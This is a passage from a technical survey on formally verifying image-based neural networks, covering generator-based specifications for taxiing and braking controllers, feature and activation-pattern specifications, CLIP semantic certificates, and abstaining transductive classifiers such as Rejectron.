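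A second analysis works forwards from every state within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, and computes which cells the aircraft could reach after each step. The set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the centreline and stops changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on. The codes may take any permitted values at every step, so the guarantee covers scenery that changes abruptly from one image to the next.

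### Errors that build up over time

This method can make a safe controller look unsafe. In the example above, the upper bound of −2.53 degrees combines the largest heading error with the weakest steering, although the controller normally steers harder when the heading error is larger. Interval arithmetic similarly ignores the dependence between x and −x when it adds them. The method then rounds the result up to whole cells, and the imprecision from both sources accumulates with every step.

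Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce the first loss by analysing the generator, the controller and the motion together. They reduce the second by computing two steps before rounding. In their runs, the original method ended with 661 reachable cells, the joint analysis with 383, and the two-step version with 240, or 1.5 per cent of the grid. The two-step version was more precise but took 3,955 hours of computation, compared with 51 for the one-step version.

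With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the original method could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, but the two-step version could. The original method's failure was therefore not evidence that the controller was unsafe.

Rounding weakened the analysis more in a second example, in which a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 by 100 grid of cells. With 20 images per second, the one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even those with the car almost stationary and nearly 60 metres away. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car that moves a millimetre may cross into the next one. If the analysis allows the car to enter a new cell every 0.05 seconds, a nearly stationary car appears to approach at 12 metres per second.

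Computing three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe, and simulations found crashes from 3,463 others, leaving 38.7 per cent undecided. Reducing the rate to 5 images per second made the controller slightly worse, with simulated crashes from 3,617 cells, but the analysis then proved 6,035 cells safe and left only 3.5 per cent undecided. A developer who chose the version with more proved cells would therefore have picked the worse controller.

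### Specifications without the true state

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) introduces SEVIN, which verifies two networks that steer a simulated car. An autoencoder compresses each camera image into a code of eight numbers, and SEVIN uses no state separate from this code. It groups the codes by steering command and draws a convex region around sampled codes in each group. A verifier then checks that the controller's commands stay in the group's range for every image the decoder can generate from that region.

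Two of the five properties concern the direction of steering, and three require the command to stay within a narrower range. To cover brightness and motion blur, Parameshwaran and Wang added altered images to the data and trained a new autoencoder for each type and level of alteration. The table shows how many of the five properties the verifier proved for each controller.

| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
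|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not reported | 3 |
| Vertical blur, 1–2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Vertical blur, 3–4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Vertical blur, 5–6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

Nearly all of the proofs took less than a second, but they do not show that the car steers correctly. The simulator's autopilot supplied the commands for training, but the formal definition of the groups uses the controller's own output. If the controller consistently steers left on a certain kind of right-hand bend, those images belong to the "left" group, and the property requires it to keep steering left. Grouping the images by the road's actual curvature, which a simulator can supply, would remove this circularity.

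Two benchmarks in the 2026 VNN-COMP competition also lack an independent right answer. One uses generators that draw a vehicle at a requested distance. Each is joined to the discriminator it was trained with, which estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools each solved 20 of 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. A counterexample may mean that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or that the discriminator misjudged a correct picture. Either fault would matter to anyone planning to use such a generator in a proof, so the benchmark is a useful check on the method.

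The other benchmark uses the taxiing network of Katz and colleagues to test whether its output stays close to that of simpler linear models. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. The counterexample is a point where a linear model's error exceeds its stated margin, not one where the aircraft leaves the runway. Verifiers now handle this small network easily, so a larger generator with more realistic images would be a better test.

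### From drawn images to camera images

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety on generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. The taxiing example has two gaps, one between the runway and the flight simulator and another between the simulator and the image generator. Researchers have mostly measured the second.

Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 training images and recorded the Euclidean distances. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed from the training image by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line, and it occurred at the limit of the range of states. They also used these distances to find a serious fault in another generator, which drew only the stretches between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out every view of a dash.

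Serrano and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.823 between simulator images and their reconstructions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The comparison involves no photographs, and the score does not measure how much the remaining differences affect the network. Parameshwaran and Wang use a more relevant measure, the change in the controller's output when a reconstruction replaces the original image. They aim for a change of about 1 per cent, but their proofs assume such a bound without establishing it.

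For numerical estimates, this kind of measure can be added directly to the proved error bound. Suppose the network's estimate for a real image differs by at most δ from its estimate for some permitted drawing of the same state. If the proof bounds the error on drawings by ε, the error on the real image is at most ε + δ. If ε is 25 centimetres and δ is 10, the guarantee weakens to 35 centimetres but still holds. A classifier's label does not degrade gradually like this, because a small difference between the images may change it from "bird" to "bicycle".

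An engineer could also widen the steering range in every cell to allow for δ and repeat the runway analysis. The largest δ for which the proof still succeeds would show how accurate the images need to be. Test drives with independent position measurements could then check whether real images meet that requirement. This check would still be statistical, and it would have to include wet surfaces, low sun and other conditions missing from the simulated data. Shrinking the images to 128 grey pixels probably helps, because it removes much of the detail that differs between simulated and camera images.

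Position and heading suit this approach because instruments can measure them and because they determine most of what appears in the camera image on a particular runway. The codes supply the rest, such as markings and light. Pedestrians are harder to specify this way. Their positions are measurable, but their clothes, postures and surroundings vary far more than a runway does, and no short list of parameters covers them all.

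For the question "is this a bird?", the state would be the single word "bird", and the codes would have to supply the species, pose, background and everything else in the picture. No instrument can confirm that each image clearly shows a bird, so people would have to judge the generator's output.

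## Specifications taken from a network's own features and from text prompts

The inner layers of a network trained on photographs compute values, called features, that respond to wings, wheels or lane markings. Some researchers therefore write the specification as a condition on features instead of pixels or scene parameters. This approach doesn't require a formula or simulator for the image, but users have to trust that the features represent what the specification assumes.

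### A detector for bends in the road

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) examines an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to. The goal was to prove that the network's output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. The condition on the output is a simple inequality, but there is no formula for "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixel values.

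They therefore train a small second network, a detector, on images that people have labelled as showing a right bend or not. For each image, the detector's input is n, the list of values the image produces in one of the driving network's last layers. A verifier then searches for a list n for which the detector reports a right bend and the remaining layers output a far-left steering direction. If no such list exists, no image can cause this combination, because every image produces some n. The verifier can therefore ignore all the earlier layers.

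Many combinations of neuron values correspond to no road scene, and allowing all of them makes most proofs fail. Cheng and colleagues recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on training images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, and restricted the search to those ranges. Sometimes they also had to limit the differences between the values of neighbouring neurons. When the car is in use, a monitor warns if a value leaves its range, because the proof then no longer applies.

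With these limits they proved the property about steering far left, but they could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend. They suspected a fault in the network itself. The detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes was hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information its output doesn't need, which may leave no trace of those vehicles in its last layers.

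The proof covers only the bends that the detector recognizes. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it, and they offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. If one image in ten shows a right bend and the detector misses 2 per cent of those, γ is 0.2 per cent and the guarantee has probability 99.8 per cent. That figure includes all the straight roads, and the proof covers 98 per cent of the images that show a right bend.

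The missed images may also be the dangerous ones. Suppose glare in an image of a right bend makes the early layers produce values typical of a left bend. The detector takes only those values as input, so it detects no right bend, and the car steers left. The proof remains valid because the specification doesn't cover this image.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, measured how much such detectors miss when each is a single rule, a list of thresholds on a few neurons. On MNIST, a rule that reported a feature was right 99.6 per cent of the time on average, but it found only 60 per cent of the images with that feature. They compare these figures with earlier results for an object detector for self-driving cars, which averaged 74 and 32 per cent. The rule for pedestrians found 35 per cent of the images with pedestrians, so a specification that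 relied on it would leave out the other 65 per cent. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combines up to ten rules per feature, which raised the share found by 26 points on MNIST and 31 points on images of lymphoma tissue and lowered precision by less than one point. The tests did not include driving images, where the single rules had missed most.

### Patterns of active neurons

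The specifications in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) require no labels beyond those of the ordinary training set. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. A neural activation pattern requires some neurons to be active and some to be inactive, and lets the rest be either.

To find the pattern for the digit 1, a program runs all the training images of 1s through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, neurons that are active for at least 99 per cent of the images go on the first list, and those active for at most 1 per cent go on the second. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern:

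| Threshold δ | Test images of 1s that follow the pattern | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The verifier must then prove that the network returns "1" for every image that follows the pattern, however far it is from any training image. Fixing a neuron's state makes this easier, because its ReLU is then linear. The proof succeeded at δ = 0.99. A user can check whether it covers a new image by running the network once and comparing the neurons' states with the pattern.

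*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that norm balls around the training images cover none of the test images, even at a maximum distance of 0.2. Comparing them with activation patterns in this way is a little unfair, since researchers normally draw norm balls around the test images themselves. But activation patterns have the advantage that one proof, made in advance, applies to images not yet seen.

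The 2024 work also enlarges the region each pattern covers. Its most thorough method tries removing each neuron from the pattern in turn and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images that follow it from 72 to 99 per cent. By a rough estimate, the volume of the region grew by factors of between a million and a billion for the digits 0, 1 and 4. The method needed more than 700 verifier runs per digit, and current verifiers cannot handle such patterns on VGG-19, a large ImageNet network.

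On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues required an altered image to lie within a norm ball around the original and to follow the pattern of the original's class. With δ = 0.9, they proved robustness against one rival label for three of seven images at a maximum distance of 0.12, ten times the earlier bound. The seven images came from a set with known counterexamples. The network still misclassifies any counterexamples that the specification excludes, and an attacker has no reason to follow the pattern.

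### An angle between two prompts

Activation patterns describe a class but not a change such as "more triangular". *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a change with two text prompts, whereas earlier methods took it from a separately trained image generator. The method works on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns each image and each text into an embedding, a vector of length 1, and training makes the embeddings of matching images and texts point in similar directions.

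CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding z with the embedding u_c of a text prompt for each label c, such as "a photo of a gyoza" or "a photo of a samosa". It returns the label with the largest inner product z · u_c, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors when both have length 1.

Suppose the two prompts that specify the change are "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. Let e₁ be the first embedding, and let e₂ be the unit vector in the plane at right angles to e₁, on the side of the second embedding. The image's embedding splits into a part in this plane, with length r and angle φ, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to the plane. Turning the part in the plane and leaving the remainder alone gives

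z(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The angle φ sets how large the change is. It starts at the image's own angle and, in the simplest version, ends at the angle of the second prompt. The resulting vector always has length 1, so it is a possible embedding. Yang and colleagues use two prompts that differ only in the word for the attribute, to keep other changes out of the plane.

The lead of label c over a rival c′ is the inner product of z(φ) with u_c − u_c′, which works out as

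A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A = r e₁ · (u_c − u_c′), B = r e₂ · (u_c − u_c′) and C = z⊥ · (u_c − u_c′). The first two terms add up to a single wave, R cos(φ − ψ), with R = √(A² + B²) and a shift ψ that depends on A and B. The lead is therefore zero only where cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R, which normally happens at no more than two angles in a full turn. A program solves this equation for every pair of labels and sorts the solutions that fall in the range. Between neighbouring solutions the label cannot change, so the certificate gives the exact flip points, without sampling or loose bounds.

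The main example uses an image of gyoza (Japanese dumplings). On a scale from 0 (the original image) to 1 (the full change to "triangular"), the label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and is "samosa" from there on. Some invented values reproduce this result. If φ runs from 0 to 30 degrees and the lead of "gyoza" over "samosa" is 0.1 cos φ − 0.1 sin φ − 0.053, the lead starts at 0.047, reaches zero at 23 degrees and ends at −0.016. Since 23/30 is 0.77, the certificate covers the first 77 per cent of the range.

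For the same picture, the prompt "a soft photo of gyoza" flips the label to "dumplings" at 0.63, while "on a plate" never flips it. Making a samosa "round" changes its label to "gyoza".

It is hard to say whether the flip at 0.77 is a mistake, because no image corresponds to that point. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, so the label should not change. But the dataset images nearest to the end of the path are samosas, and if the embedding there represents a samosa, the new label is right. With an image generator, people could look at the picture and decide.

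The number 0.77 also depends on where the range ends. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of an attribute "does not admit an objective canonical scale", and give the size of "big" as an example. They offer two possible endpoints: the angle of the second prompt or the angle of a reference image that shows the attribute. If the invented range ended at 20 degrees instead of 30, all of it would be certified, with no change to the model or the image. Image rotation doesn't have this ambiguity, because its angle can be measured directly.

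### How well the path follows real images

To test the paths, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which an attribute gradually changes. They fitted an arc through the embeddings of each sequence and computed the share of the range over which the label stays the same. The discrepancy is the average difference between this share and the share on the path from the prompts. If the label stays the same for 70 per cent of one path and 77 per cent of the other, the difference is 7 percentage points. The table compares some of the results with those of an older method that blends two images pixel by pixel.

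| Images | Change | Endpoint from text | Endpoint from image | Pixel blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, generated | Colour | 6.9% | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Food, generated | Colour | 9.6% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Cars, real | Colour | 11.3% | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| Cars, real | Viewpoint | 8.2% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| Aircraft, real | Background | 14.9% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Aircraft, real | Viewpoint | 26.8% | 27.4% | 31.9% |

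The prompts usually do better than blending. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the two shares differ by about a quarter of the whole range, too much for the certificate to be useful. At least eight of the 24 comparisons on real images have a discrepancy of exactly zero, but the discrepancy is also zero when the label changes on neither path. Yang and colleagues point out that such cases provide little evidence about where the flip points are.

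The real sequences also depend on CLIP, which ranked groups of images by their similarity to the prompts before the researchers picked representative images by hand. If CLIP associates an attribute with the wrong images, the sequence may contain the same error. The generated sequences are better evidence in this respect, because other models produced them and the researchers removed those that did not show the intended change.

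Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested how well CLIP's embeddings order images by measured attributes. For each attribute, they looked for the direction in the embedding space that gave the best order, and scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. One version of CLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.92 for people's ages, but 0.36 for heads turned left or right and 0.02 for heads tilted sideways. The low scores for head pose may help explain the poor result for aircraft, though not the good one for cars.

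A real photograph of a triangular gyoza may also lie off the path, because matching images and texts do not have identical embeddings. The misalignment budget, another δ, is the largest distance from the path that the certificate covers. A deviation of δ changes the lead of c over c′ by at most δ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the label cannot change wherever its lead over every other label exceeds that bound. In the invented example, if the embeddings of the two label prompts are 0.6 apart and δ is 0.05, the lead must exceed 0.03. It does so only up to about 9 degrees, which reduces the certified fraction of the range from 0.77 to 0.30.

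Yang and colleagues define δ as a bound on the distance between an image's embedding and that of a matching text. They leave its value to the user, since measuring it would require more annotated data. They sampled embeddings within this bound and found that the label almost never changed where the certificate applied. But the inequality already guarantees this, and the experiment could not show whether real photographs stay within the bound. Even if the cosine between the image and text embeddings were 0.9, the distance would be √(2 − 1.8), or 0.45, and with δ that large the gyoza certificate would guarantee nothing.

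### When the model under test supplies the meaning

Unlike a 10-degree rotation, which is the same for every network, "triangular" in these certificates means whatever CLIP, the model under test, has learned to associate with the word. If tilting a real object moves its embedding in a direction unrelated to the word "tilted", CLIP may mislabel photographs of tilted objects even when the certificate for "tilted" covers the whole range.

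Some visible differences hardly affect the embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but that a model trained only on images encodes very differently. *un²CLIP* (2025) lists nine kinds of detail that CLIP often misreads in such pairs, including orientation, colour and viewpoint. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), image pairs with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 differed in details that changed the right answer to a question, and people reliably noticed the differences. A specification based on these embeddings can barely distinguish the two images in such a pair.

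Detectors and activation patterns have the same problem. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues generated images that produce nearly the same values in a chosen layer as a natural photograph. Images generated for deep layers resembled noise, and people's guesses about their content were close to chance, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Adversarial training helped most but did not eliminate the problem. A detector that reads such a layer would respond similarly to the noise and the photograph, so a specification for "bird" could include images that nobody would recognize as a bird.

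At its limit, the approach proves only that every image f labels "1" gets the label "1" from f, which is true of any classifier. On MNIST, an accurate network would give this empty specification a coverage of well over 95 per cent. Every provable pattern for the digit 1 lies inside the set of images that the network labels "1", and freeing more neurons brings the pattern closer to that whole set. High coverage of the test images is therefore not enough to make a pattern a good definition of the digit. At δ = 0.99, 24 of the 10,000 test digits followed the pattern of a digit other than their official label. Geng and colleagues show some of these images and argue that the official labels are wrong. That is plausible for untidy handwriting, but it would not justify counting an image that looks like noise as a digit.

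One remedy is to take the meaning from a different model. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use concepts from CLIP to check a separate image classifier, a ResNet18. A typical property is that whenever the ResNet predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" is stronger in the image than "ears". They compared the concepts with attributes that people had marked on the images, and most of the expected relations held for nearly all test images of trucks and cars. They state that a proof of such a property is sound only relative to this concept map.

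To keep the proof small, the method uses a linear map to translate the ResNet's features into CLIP's embedding space instead of running CLIP's image encoder. The translated features can carry over the ResNet's mistakes. For one photograph of a plane, CLIP by itself gave the right label, but the ResNet and the translated features both gave "ship". Verifying against CLIP's own embedding of the image would avoid this, but the verifier would then also have to process CLIP's image encoder.

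Combining several models may also help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, generated images that match a photograph in the late layers of several networks at once. The images generated from a group of convolutional networks were recognizable, while those from a single network were not. So a specification that several such networks must agree on should exclude much of the noise. Combining transformers, the design behind many newer image models, did not make the images recognizable.

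Defenders of these methods can also reply that users have to check the meaning of any partial specification. They have to compare even the brightness formula x + a with real light, and they can check a feature in the same way. It does not matter that the feature came from the network if people confirm, on images chosen without the model's help, that the specification includes what it should. This is a good answer to the charge that the proofs are empty. But the check has to include images that the network gets wrong, since a specification built from the network's own features is most likely to fail on those, and the check gives no assurance against an attacker who searches for exceptions.

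Yang and colleagues say that their results should complement testing for a particular application, not serve as guarantees for safety-critical use. A flip point is still a useful prediction because it can be tested. To check the 0.77, someone could fold gyoza into increasingly triangular shapes, photograph them, and see where CLIP starts to classify them as samosas.

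## Guarantees for arbitrary inputs when the classifier may abstain

All the methods so far need someone to describe a set of images in advance, with a formula, a simulator or a network's features. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that holds for any test images, but the classifier must be allowed to abstain, which learning theorists call "selective" classification. The learning is also "transductive", meaning that the learner receives the whole batch of unlabelled test images in advance and only has to label those.

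The guarantee requires abstention because an attacker could send images unlike anything in the training data, whose labels the learner cannot know. It also requires the batch because an attacker could find one misclassified image and send it thousands of times. A classifier that decides about each image separately would get every copy wrong, but in a batch the copies form a suspicious cluster.

The learner fits a classifier h to n labelled training examples drawn from a distribution P. Then n test examples are drawn from P, and an attacker who knows h, the true labels and the learner's algorithm replaces any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The learner receives the altered batch without labels and decides which inputs to abstain on. There are only two labels, and the true labelling function f must belong to a known class C of classifiers.

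The guarantee depends on the size of C, measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d, the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For example, d is 2 if C consists of intervals on a line, with positive labels inside the interval and negative ones outside. Intervals can give two points any of the four combinations of labels, but they cannot make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative.

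### Looking for a rival classifier

The algorithm, Rejectron, first picks an h in C that makes no errors on the training data. It then searches C for a rival c with the highest score, where the score is

(share of the test batch on which c and h differ) − (n + 1) · (share of the training examples on which they differ).

A single disagreement with h on the training data lowers a rival's score by more than disagreements on the entire test batch can raise it, so the best rival c always agrees with h on every training example. If c's score exceeds a tolerance ε, Rejectron abstains on the test examples where c and h differ and repeats the search on the rest. Otherwise it stops and uses h to classify the remaining examples. Each round of abstention removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε such rounds.

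Suppose the training examples on a line are positive at 4, 5 and 6 and negative at 1, 2, 8 and 9, and h is the interval from 4 to 6. The test batch has five ordinary points (1.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 8.5) and five from the attacker (3, 7, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3), and ε is 0.2. The interval from 2.5 to 7.5 also fits the training data but differs from h on all five of the attacker's points, half the batch. Rejectron therefore abstains between 2.5 and 4 and between 6 and 7.5. No interval that fits the training data disagrees with h on the other five points, so the search ends. If the true interval runs from 3.5 to 7.15, abstaining prevents errors at 7 and 7.1 but gives up correct answers at 3, 7.2 and 7.3.

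Rejectron can still make errors. Suppose the training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 9, all negative, and h labels everything negative. A short positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. If four of ten test points lie between 6 and 7, a classifier that labels an interval there positive disagrees with h on 40 per cent of the batch, so Rejectron abstains on those four points. A lone test point at 3.5 makes up only 10 per cent of the batch, which is below the tolerance, so Rejectron labels it negative, which may be wrong.

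### The bounds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any distribution P and any f in C, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training and ordinary test examples. Whatever the attacker does, Rejectron mislabels at most a share ε* of the test batch, and its rule for abstaining excludes at most a share ε* of the original, unaltered test examples, where

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

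and the algorithm runs with tolerance ε*. For intervals, with δ = 0.05, ε* is 21 per cent for 1,000 training examples, 7.6 per cent for 10,000 and 0.9 per cent for a million.

The bound on errors holds because f agrees with h on all the training data and is therefore a possible rival. If h answered more than a share ε* of the batch wrongly, f would score above the tolerance and the search would continue. The bound on abstention holds because Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and the ordinary test examples come from the same distribution. A region with no training examples is therefore unlikely to contain many ordinary test examples, and a small d limits how many different regions the algorithm could choose.

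Lowering the tolerance reduces errors but increases abstention. With 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the bound on abstention for intervals rises to 57 per cent. In ordinary learning, where test examples come from P, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

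A second theorem covers future examples when the test data come from a fixed distribution Q. The error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and the abstention rate on P is at most ε*, where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n. For intervals and 10,000 examples, the error bound is 26 per cent and the abstention bound is 13 per cent.

### What replaces the definition of a bird

This does not contradict the argument against certifying human-defined sets, because Rejectron's bound applies to the error rate over a batch, not to each clear image. An ε* of 7.6 per cent allows 760 errors among 10,000 test examples, so an attacker who alters only 100 of them could succeed on all 100.

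The class C is also a partial specification. One of its members must match human labels on all the examples, including the attacker's, though nobody has to know which one. Nobody can check this for photographs. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of up to η on both the training and test distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and abstention rates are both below √(η/8). If η is 0.4 per cent, the rate at which Song and colleagues' labellers differed from the official labels on plain digits, this bound is 2.2 per cent.

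The theorem limits abstention only on ordinary examples, as the bird-or-bicycle contest did with its clean photographs. Rejectron may therefore abstain on every altered image, and on the whole batch if the attacker alters all of it. This is acceptable if people can look at the images it leaves unclassified. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a system daily on uploaded images and flagging the doubtful ones for inspection. Abstaining would not help a car that has to recognize a pedestrian immediately.

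### Putting a price on abstaining

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, combine the two rates into one loss ("OOD" means out of distribution). An error costs 1 and an abstention costs a fixed smaller amount α. Their algorithm considers every classifier in C that fits the training data, and chooses where to abstain so that the loss is as small as possible if the worst of them is the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the batch is at most

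α · (share of altered examples) + (2d · log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The first term is the loss a learner would have if it knew which examples the attacker had altered and abstained on those. The second term shrinks with d/n, as in ordinary learning. For intervals and 10,000 examples it is 0.6 per cent, so if α is 0.1 and the attacker alters a fifth of the batch, the loss is at most 2.6 per cent. The bound avoids the √(d/n) limit because the algorithm no longer has to control errors and abstentions separately, although the loss could still consist entirely of errors.

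### Computation

Finding the best rival to h is the computationally hard step. Rejectron builds an artificial dataset in which training examples keep h's labels and test examples get the opposite labels, then looks for the classifier in C that makes the fewest errors on it. Usually no classifier in C fits this dataset perfectly, and finding the best one is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

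Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduce this requirement. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the examples that h labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out examples that clearly come from the test batch, and abstains on those. The algorithm needs only a learner that tolerates noise in one direction. They also prove that this requirement is necessary, because any algorithm with Rejectron's type of guarantee would provide such a learner. An efficient algorithm with this guarantee would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory even if it worked only for conjunctions, which are rules such as "has wings and a beak and no wheels".

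Later researchers made progress by assuming that the training data follow a known, simple distribution, although photographs do not. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary, when the training data follow a normal distribution. It also covered decision trees on uniformly random bits. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several richer classes, including combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces.

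Some such assumption appears unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when the training distribution can be anything, learning to either label a whole batch or refuse all of it is just as hard as learning to abstain on individual inputs. In that setting, even halfspaces cannot be learned efficiently under standard hardness assumptions. They can be if the learner may request labels for examples of its own choosing before the test batch arrives. For images, people would have to supply those labels, and a grid of pixels chosen by an algorithm may not show anything they can identify.

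### Unknown perturbations without abstaining

Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), covers both Rejectron and a setting where the classifier must always answer and the learner does not know the perturbation set. For the second setting, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) give the learner an attack oracle in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either returns an altered version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

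They prove that learning is possible in this setting exactly when C has a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force when examples arrive one at a time. This number is infinite for intervals. If the true interval ends between 6 and 8, the adversary can ask about 7, declare the answer wrong, and keep asking about the middle of whichever half remains. Rejectron can handle intervals because it receives the test examples together and may abstain on the gap.

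A perfect oracle for "every image a person would still call a bird" would need a complete search guided by human judgment. If an imperfect attack program replaces the oracle, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same program, and only if the program does not adapt.

### Tests on images

Rejectron's bound is useless for modern image classifiers at realistic sample sizes. The VC dimension d of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If d is one million, reducing ε* to 10 per cent requires nearly 7 billion training images and as many test images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

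Goldwasser and colleagues also tried the idea without the guarantee, using classifiers trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of each test batch was ordinary letters. The other half was capitals in one batch and, in another, eight misclassified images, each repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to one pixel. They used a simplified form of URejectron, a variant that ignores the training labels. A network learns to distinguish training images from test images, and the classifier abstains on those that the network clearly identifies as test images. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and abstentions on ordinary letters low. SelectiveNet, which decides whether to abstain on each image separately, had an error rate of 0.81 per cent on the batch with capitals but misclassified the repeated images.

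URejectron did worse on photographs of traffic signs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, ran it with a ResNet18. It rejected altered images from one common attack but made many errors on those from another, which it accepted because they looked so similar to ordinary test images. It also rejected all images that the researchers had slightly brightened. This happened because URejectron ignores labels, and a harmless change can make test images easy to distinguish from training images.

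Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, compared several defences against attacks limited to a distance of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On an altered image, either the right label or an abstention counts as correct, but abstaining on an unaltered image is an error.

| Method | Uses the test batch | May abstain | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | no | 89.7% | 44.8% |
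| Adversarial training with abstention | no | yes | 96.8% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial retraining on each batch | yes | no | 94.3% | 54.1% |
| URejectron | yes | yes | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| TLDR | yes | yes | 97.2% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, URejectron did best with a setting under which it never abstained, and other settings brought its accuracy close to zero. Palumbo and colleagues' own method, TLDR, trains on the test batch as well as the training data, and abstains when a small change to an image alters the predicted label. It shows that abstention and access to the test batch can help a real image classifier, but it relies on a norm ball again and so loses Rejectron's main attraction. Its accuracy was also measured against particular attacks and is not certified.

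Searching for a rival has worked better for estimating errors. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses this search to bound a deep classifier's average error on an unlabelled batch, with no abstention. The rival, or critic, is a linear function of the network's features, chosen to agree with the classifier on ordinary images and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. Suppose the classifier's error on ordinary images is 5 per cent, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 per cent of those images and 30 per cent of the new batch. The bound on the new error is then 5 + 30 − 3 = 32 per cent, plus 2.7 points for sampling error with 10,000 images of each kind and a 95 per cent confidence level.

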